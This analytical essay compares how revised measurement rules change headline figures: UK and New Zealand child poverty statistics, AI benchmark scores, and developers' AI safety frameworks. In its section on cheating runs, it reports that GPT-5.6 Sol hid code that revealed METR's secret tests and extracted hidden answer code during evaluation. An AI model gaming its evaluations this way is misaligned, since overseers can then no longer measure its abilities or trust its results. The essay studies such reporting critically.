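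The Child Poverty Action Group liked the new questions but saw no clear reason for dropping the one on local visits or stopping at 18. It also objected that one "best" person, typically whoever pays the bills, answers for the whole household, so the headline rate cannot show how experiences differ between children in the same home. That is a serious limitation, but it is no reason to think that the new threshold makes the government's record look better. The group suspected that the decision to scrap the census had prompted the redesign, but the new survey would have required some adjustment anyway.

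In the year to June 2024, the last measured on the old index, 13.4% of children were in hardship, compared with 13.3% in 2018. Because the rate changed so little in six years, even a small difference between the two indices could determine whether the government appears to have made progress.

### The three changes compared

The marks of a motivated change separate the three cases fairly well.

| | Britain, 2015–16 | Britain, 2026 | New Zealand, 2026 |
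|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Days after poor figures, with failure expected | After years of preparation | After a new survey began |
| Direction | Removed targets that were out of reach | Lowered relative poverty, raised absolute | Not clear from the rule |
| Disclosure | Full | Full, with notice and methods papers | Full, with a methods paper |
| Earlier figures | Old series kept after a Lords defeat | Recomputed to 2021–22, the rest delayed | Adjusted to fit the old series |
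| Who decided | Ministers and Parliament | DWP statisticians, on the regulator's advice | The Government Statistician |

The 2015–16 change is the most suspect of the three, even though ministers were open about it. Duncan Smith probably believed what he said, since he had criticised the relative measure for a decade. But he chose to act when the targets were becoming an embarrassment, and his party did not guarantee publication of the old figures until it lost a vote.

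In 2026 the statisticians worked inside a ministry whose minister answers for child poverty, which could have created a conflict of interest. However, in 2021 the regulator had recommended using benefit records, the project had begun under the previous government, and the minister, Diana Johnson, disclosed both changes and the direction of each on the day of publication (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026)).

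### How a sound revision can still help a government

The number of poor children fell from 4.5 million in the figures published in 2025 to 4.0 million in those published in 2026 because the method changed. Under the new method, the child poverty rate was 27% in both years. Clegg warned the day after publication that people should not mistake the revision for real progress.

Projections are affected too. In February 2026 DWP projected that 4.2 million children would be in poverty in 2029–30 (*Low income poverty projections for children, FYE 2025 to FYE 2031*, 2026). In July it projected 3.6 million (*Low income poverty projections for children, FYE 2026 to FYE 2031*, 2026). The later projection starts from the revised data, which may explain about 400,000 of the difference, with new assumptions explaining the rest. That is as large as the whole reduction DWP projects for this Parliament.

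The new base year also gives ministers a favourable figure they could cite. Absolute and relative poverty are equal by definition in the base year, so both child poverty rates were 27% in 2024–25. The absolute rate was down from 30% the year before. Part of that fall may be due to sampling error. The IFS thinks the 5% rise in median income in 2024–25 partly reverses an implausible fall in earnings in the previous survey.

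The Centre for Social Justice has also revived the old complaint about the 60% line, objecting in the BBC's *Child poverty figures in the UK expected to be revised down* that many of the children the government plans to lift out of poverty live just below it. The government has partly addressed this by adding a second headline metric, deep material poverty, which counts children who lack at least four of 13 essentials and is not affected by benefit records.

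The order of the corrections has suited ministers. DWP first made the one that lowers relative poverty and postponed another that may raise it by giving more weight to the benefit recipients whom the survey misses. It attributed the delay to technical problems and a lack of data, and nothing suggests otherwise. The IFS says it is too early to know the postponed correction's effect, while Clegg expects poverty rates to go up. Even with linked records, the share of benefit receipt that the survey missed rose from 7% in 2021–22 to 13% in 2024–25. If Clegg is right, the new series has been understating poverty by more each year, and the flat rate for children could hide a small rise.

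## AI capability scores: one model, several numbers

British statisticians who change a poverty measure answer to a regulator and publish papers on the method, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models, choose the settings and announce the results in their product launch posts. The developers' headline metrics are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. In September 2026, one model scored 63% and almost 100% on the same test on the same day, although readers tend to treat a score as a property of the model.

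Companies are under pressure to report high scores mainly for commercial reasons. A high ranking helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) in Fortune. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may also sell shares to the public in 2027.

### What a score depends on besides the model

- The task set. OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI model can operate a desktop computer, has 108 tasks. OpenAI reports results for the subset that works without internet access, which has 82.
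- The harness is the software around the model during a test. It supplies tools, decides what the model can remember and sets the rules of the attempt.
- The number of attempts. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's newest model solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- The scoring rule decides whether a nearly finished task earns most of the marks or none.
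- Excluded runs. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that improves itself, reports that one of the 82 OSWorld tasks failed during setup and never received a valid score. The researchers counted it as zero. Leaving it out would have raised their averages slightly.

Every tester has to make a choice on all five points, and often more than one choice is reasonable. A comparison between two models, or between an old model and its successor, is misleading if those choices differ.

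### ARC-AGI-3: two harnesses on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the test and keeps some of the games hidden from developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation published two results on those hidden games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter".

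The two harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations.

OpenAI had argued for these two features five weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

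ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The results at four of these levels show how much the harness affected Astra's score.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

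OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and listed its score as 99.9% in a table, beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness with two settings changed. ARC Prize published both of Astra's results with equal prominence and called the model a step change, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

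Astra's two results work like an overlap period, separating the effect of the new model from that of the harness. The gain from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% is 92.1 points, of which 54.9 come from the new model on the Standard harness (7.8% to 62.7%) and 37.2 from the change of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the two models on the same harness and admits that the outlet's launch coverage had compared scores from different ones. The gain from the harness also depends on the model, since the same two settings added 25 points for Sol, although on different games.

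OpenAI has a good argument for its harness, since its customers use models that retain their earlier reasoning and a test without that memory measures a different product. ARC Prize also has a good argument for a shared interface, which allows a fair comparison between companies and which a truly general intelligence should be able to handle. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he concedes "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. The article's headline makes a faulty comparison between Sol's 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness and Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games with the official one.

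ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. Its testing policy caps each run on the hidden games at $10,000, yet it lists Astra's runs at between $17,000 and $50,000, a discrepancy that remains unexplained. If earlier models had to stay under the cap, that is another difference between how their scores and Astra's were produced.

### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copies, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI also changed the score it listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. That tier has so few problems that a fall of almost ten points means about four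 fewer correct answers.

A draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI's stated rule is to report the highest score at any effort level, so it probably just switched to the higher score.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few points between runs and that it had been correcting its estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, agreed that settings often change in the last days before a launch.

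The edits only weakly support the suspicion that OpenAI planned them to flatter Astra. Some made Astra look better against Anthropic's models, but others raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI also temporarily raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. It then restored the 5.5% and said in a footnote that the test's 300-turn limit had held Sol back. Haste explains these edits at least as well as a plan to flatter Astra does. Most of the argument would have been settled if OpenAI had stated what changed each time it revised a score, as Chen suggests companies should.

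### Does a cheating run count as a success?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a metric called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a January 2026 post on METR's website about common misreadings, one of the metric's creators explained that a horizon of ten hours does not mean the model can work alone for ten hours.

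METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

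Ten invented runs show how the choice works. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in five, fails honestly in two and cheats in three.

| Cheating runs count as | Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | 8 of 10, or 80% |

The differences grow when testers convert success rates into a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose all ten runs were on eight-hour tasks, and the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. In the first row, the odds are five to five, so the horizon is eight hours. In the second, they are five to two, or 2.5, so tasks can be 2.5 times longer before the odds fall to even, which gives a horizon of 20 hours. In the third, they are eight to two,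 or 4, which gives 32 hours.

Sol's actual estimates range much more widely, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, partly because METR has few very long tasks. When METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. Beyond eight hours, the estimate depends mostly on extending a curve.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants to know whether the model will do the work, since a program that only passes the tests is no use. But it may understate ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as it did on the others, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes rewards something other than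 the intended skill. (Someone worried about what a model can do to its testers might still want to know how often it succeeds by any means.)

How cheating is counted also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure. Sol's estimate was more than twenty times higher when cheating counted as success.

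METR published all three numbers and considered none of them robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

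### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OpenAI's launch post reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's paper, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports 20.6% for the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule.

A typical OSWorld task, such as claiming expenses from a pile of receipts and emails, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Testers mark it against some 27 checkpoints. If sᵢ is the share of the marks a model earns on task i, and there are N tasks, the two scores are:

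- partial credit: the sum of all sᵢ, divided by N
- full completion: the number of tasks with sᵢ = 1, divided by N

A model that passes almost every checkpoint can still finish few tasks. If each task had 27 checkpoints and the model had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would score 95% with partial credit but complete only 25% of tasks (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Raising the chance to 98% would add three points to the partial-credit score and bring the completion rate to 58%. Real checkpoints are not independent, because one early mistake can spoil several later steps, but published results show the same kind of gap.

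| System | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |

The second row comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a Chinese family of models. The next two come from Steel.dev, which collects results developers report about their own systems. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

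On partial credit, Astra leads Opus 4.8 by 17.8 points, not 52, and even this compares a score on the offline subset with one on the full set. Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% is not enough to work out how many tasks it finished. Simular's agent earned almost the same partial credit and completed 28% of tasks, but the relationship between partial credit and completion varies between systems.

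XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same mark to a model that achieves nothing and one that forgets a final check. It still chose full completion as its primary metric, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses full completion in its chart. Full completion is the more useful measure for an employer who has to redo an expense claim with one wrong figure. OpenAI labelled the partial score and the offline subset in its results table, and compared Astra with Sol and Opus 5 by the same rule, but in the main text it wrote only that Astra scored 72.6%.

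### When testers correct the yardstick

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and correcting them can change scores as much as a new model does. Four corrections in 2026 differed in who benefited and in what happened to the old scores.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from an older test in which a model must fix a bug in a real program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Models had also seen some answers during training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix for one task exactly when given only the task's number.

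The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model that hadn't memorised the answers could score at most about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. OpenAI also admitted that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and that there were signs the model had memorised the answers. These were strong reasons to drop the benchmark. Dropping it also suited OpenAI, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record.

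OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are also broken. Software and AI agents identified 200 bad tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if 30% of tasks reject correct answers, a model should not be able to score above 70% honestly. Some broken tasks instead accept incomplete fixes, but the engineers chose this as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. Memorised or copied solutions may explain some of the remaining excess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the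 projects' records.

Neither of OpenAI's audits included old scores recalculated without the flawed tasks, though OpenAI had the results to do this for at least its own models. Without such a recalculation, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was real, or whether the flaws favoured one company's models over another's.

Epoch AI handled FrontierMath better. It announced in May that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*), and then had people check them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. A breakdown on the wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350.

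Scores rose for all models, as expected when correct answers are no longer marked wrong, while the ranking stayed similar (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). OpenAI provides funding for FrontierMath, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the new version, so there is no sign that the correction favoured the sponsor. Epoch also recomputed scores for some notable older models, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Anyone who compares an old score for a model outside that selection with a new score would count the correction as progress.

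In March 2026 METR reported a correction that made progress look slower. It had fixed a mistake in the statistical model that turns test results into time horizons, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The series stayed comparable because METR applied the fix to the older models too. The effect was modest, since a 20% cut sets the series back by less than six weeks if horizons double every four months. METR also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices because the best models were reaching the limits of its tasks.

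### Chatbot Arena, 2025

The best-known dispute about selective scores concerned Chatbot Arena, a benchmark without fixed tasks. Members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a chess-style rating. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one of the models ranked second. Meta disclosed in the small print that the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

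The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. Meta denied inflating its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recalls.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the launch. A developer that can test many variants and publish only the best gains from luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance shifts each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also found that a few large companies received far more of the Arena's voting data than the makers of open models, and could use it to tune their models to voters' tastes.

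The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to all developers, that a company submitting more models does not wrong the others, and that some of the paper's figures were mistaken. They had a point about luck, since new votes after a launch gradually correct a lucky rating. But new votes do not correct for tuning, because a model tuned to please voters will keep pleasing them whether or not it is better at anything else.

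The Arena's operators have since turned it into a company, which investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, so the organisation that ranks the models now has commercial interests of its own. Developers have also become more open about choosing the best of several results. OpenAI states under its tables that it reports the maximum score at any effort level. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's six results with the Provider Adapter were all within about three points of each other. The gain could be larger on a noisier test, and readers would need all the results to see it.

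### Milestones that developers grade themselves

Some claims of progress have no outside test. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. He did not say how anyone would decide whether a system qualified.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had originally specified a date and a quantity of hardware, but not the length of the tasks or the role of people. The later description doesn't contradict his, and human interns also work under direction. But because the original goal had no pass mark, OpenAI could decide what counted as success after it knew what its system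 could do.

How human help is counted matters as much as how METR counts cheating. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Counting those runs as failures would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. That might be too strict, since a supervisor who answers one question has not done the intern's work, but "automated" can naturally be read as meaning without human help.

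Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A share like this depends heavily on how work is counted. If Claude led 26 tasks that took an hour each and people led 74 that took ten hours each, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the working time.

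Anthropic also disclosed that it had used its own models to rate who led the work. If the rating model changed between February and August, or gave higher ratings to work that resembled its own, that could explain part of the rise, though probably not all of an increase from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic could check by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the work from both months, without telling them which month each piece came from.

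## AI safety thresholds: how developers revise their own commitments

A high benchmark score helps an AI developer sell its model, but on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer benefits from a result below a certain threshold. The developer sets that threshold itself in a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. Seven of the twelve have since revised theirs.

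### A threshold, a test and a duty

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the usual design.

- A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
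- A test establishes whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model had improved by a set amount, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar work.
- A duty follows if the model has reached the threshold. For CBRN-3, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of protections against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

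Anthropic also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

"Below the threshold" works as a headline metric because it reduces a long technical report to one answer that customers and regulators can follow from model to model. A developer can keep that answer the same by changing any part of the rule. For example, the threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person a 50% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Testers might then estimate that a new model gives a 60% chance, with a margin of error from 45% to 75%.

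| What the developer changes | New rule | Result for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 80% instead of 50% | Below |
| Test | A harder task, on which the chance is 40% | Below |
| Duty | Crossing the line requires only a report | Above, but the release goes ahead |
| Burden of proof | The developer must be sure the chance exceeds 50% | Not shown to be above |

### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

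In its running log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy during the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in one field it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it extended the deadline to six months and replaced the margin with informal forecasts. It argued that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence. Both reasons are credible, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches voluntarily, but the late tests would have met the new deadline.

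On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard requires protection against attempts to steal a model's weights by criminal hackers, terrorists and the company's own employees, among others. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

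Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair point about which route is more common, but one theft might be enough, because a thief could copy the weights and pass them to anyone with the hardware to run them.

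The company disclosed the change well, publishing its reason and a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). But it called the revision "minor", and the timing suggests that it narrowed the standard while preparing to comply with it. The old standard may have been stricter than the threat required, as the company said, or stricter than the company could meet by the release date. Either way, Opus 4 had to meet a weaker standard than the one in place nine days before its release.

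### From a pause to a recommendation

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with temporary measures if necessary. Zhu (2026) compared successive frameworks commitment by commitment in *Silent Revision* and found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

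A narrower promise to pause remained until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model without the required security | "we will pause training" until the security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A model that Anthropic cannot secure | "we will delete model weights" as a last resort | No counterpart |
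| Security against theft by states | Required at the higher threshold for AI research | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Summaries of test reports when it deploys a model | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk |

Anthropic must delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the model is safe, while Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither applies if competitors are close behind and careless, a case Anthropic regards as likely enough to prepare for. In version 3.1, in April, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause.

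In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite.

- The tests had led to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- American politics had turned against regulation, so other developers were unlikely to face the same requirements.
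- One company might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest level "currently not possible".

All three reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That would have been the most misleading kind of redefinition, because the promise would have kept its name while no longer requiring anything meaningful.

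Defenders of the change add that the old promise was never absolute. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, although people could easily have got the impression that they were binding.

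Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was negative because they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. A pause would also have shown the world that a developer took the danger seriously, which a risk report is unlikely to do.

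They became more favourable on a closer reading. They judged that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They also liked the risk reports and a new list of safety goals, but noted that Anthropic still sets the goals and grades itself.

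Anthropic's revised policy changed the default level of safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the safeguards therefore stay weak, whereas the old policy would have kept them strong. Anthropic would previously have had to invoke an escape clause publicly to proceed without the stronger safeguards. The new policy allows it to do so, although its board and an outside trust must approve the risk report if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with other developers.

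### The threshold for automated AI research

Developers worry about AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up progress on every other dangerous ability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for it. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

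On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, changed the definition of the remaining threshold again.

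| Version | What a model or AI progress must reach |
|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work |
| 2.2, higher threshold | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of AI progress for which automation is plausibly a substantial cause |

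A model that could replace a junior researcher but not the whole staff would have crossed a threshold in early February and none in March. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would then have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to this. Part of the requirement remains for a new category of AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important work. For these, Anthropic must describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk, but does not have to show that the level is acceptable.

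Version 3.0 also shifted the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't rule that out. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the research threshold "at the point where we determine" that it could produce the acceleration, so uncertain cases no longer count as crossings. Anthropic made this change to the research threshold in the same month that it reported growing uncertainty. The sabotage category is more cautious, because a plausible danger is enough to meet it.

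The meaning of "two years in one" depends on the baseline rate of progress. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that computing power for the leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms adding a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year. Two years of progress is therefore a factor of 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

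Version 3.4 has no fixed period. To reach the threshold, progress must double compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without a significant contribution from AI. If that baseline were 50-fold a year instead of 35, the threshold would be 2,500-fold, about twice as high, even if the models' abilities had not changed. A relative poverty line moves in the same way. But models can now also cross the threshold by being able to replace the research staff, even if progress has not sped up. Version 3.4 is therefore not simply weaker than version 3.0, but the change makes a finding of "not reached" in July harder to compare with one in February.

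Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in 2026. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. By July, Anthropic had lowered the required harm to a level comparable to Covid-19 but raised the required ability. The model now had to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists and guide a well-funded team through the whole process. A model that helped such a team a great deal but could not replace the specialist could have met the ability test in February and failed it in July. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the threat better, which may be right if the shortage of specialists is what holds such groups back.

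### OpenAI's second framework and other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. The second version, published in April 2025, added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable ones. OpenAI disclosed the clause in the eleventh of twelve items in the changelog.

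The changelog did not mention a footnote about derived models. By Zhu's account, OpenAI wrote in the footnote that a model made from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This applies to models that OpenAI has distilled (trained on a larger model's output), quantised (compressed by rounding the weights) or fine-tuned. The exemption makes sense for compressed copies, which are usually a little less able than the original, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, which can add abilities. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, six months of fine-tuning was a reason to test a model again.

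In the first version, OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second version made outside evaluation optional, and OpenAI did not list this change in the changelog either. Other developers ranged from explaining their revisions plainly to not explaining them at all.

| Developer and date | Before | After | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
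| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" | Definitions had been "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Reviews its framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Rule for high-risk models: "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Stated the change in those words |
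| xAI, June 2026 | Releases a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | Decides whether each risk is acceptable | None |

Meta's change is smaller than it looks, because the old rule also required the company to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Even so, Meta's changelog described the change in the least flattering way. DeepMind removed a number from one of its definitions and then described its definitions as sharper.

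Clauses that let developers lower their safeguards in response to competitors can also interact. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own, which gives a third the same justification. The second and third would both still be following their frameworks. DeepMind added a provision of this type in 2025.

### How much can an outsider see?

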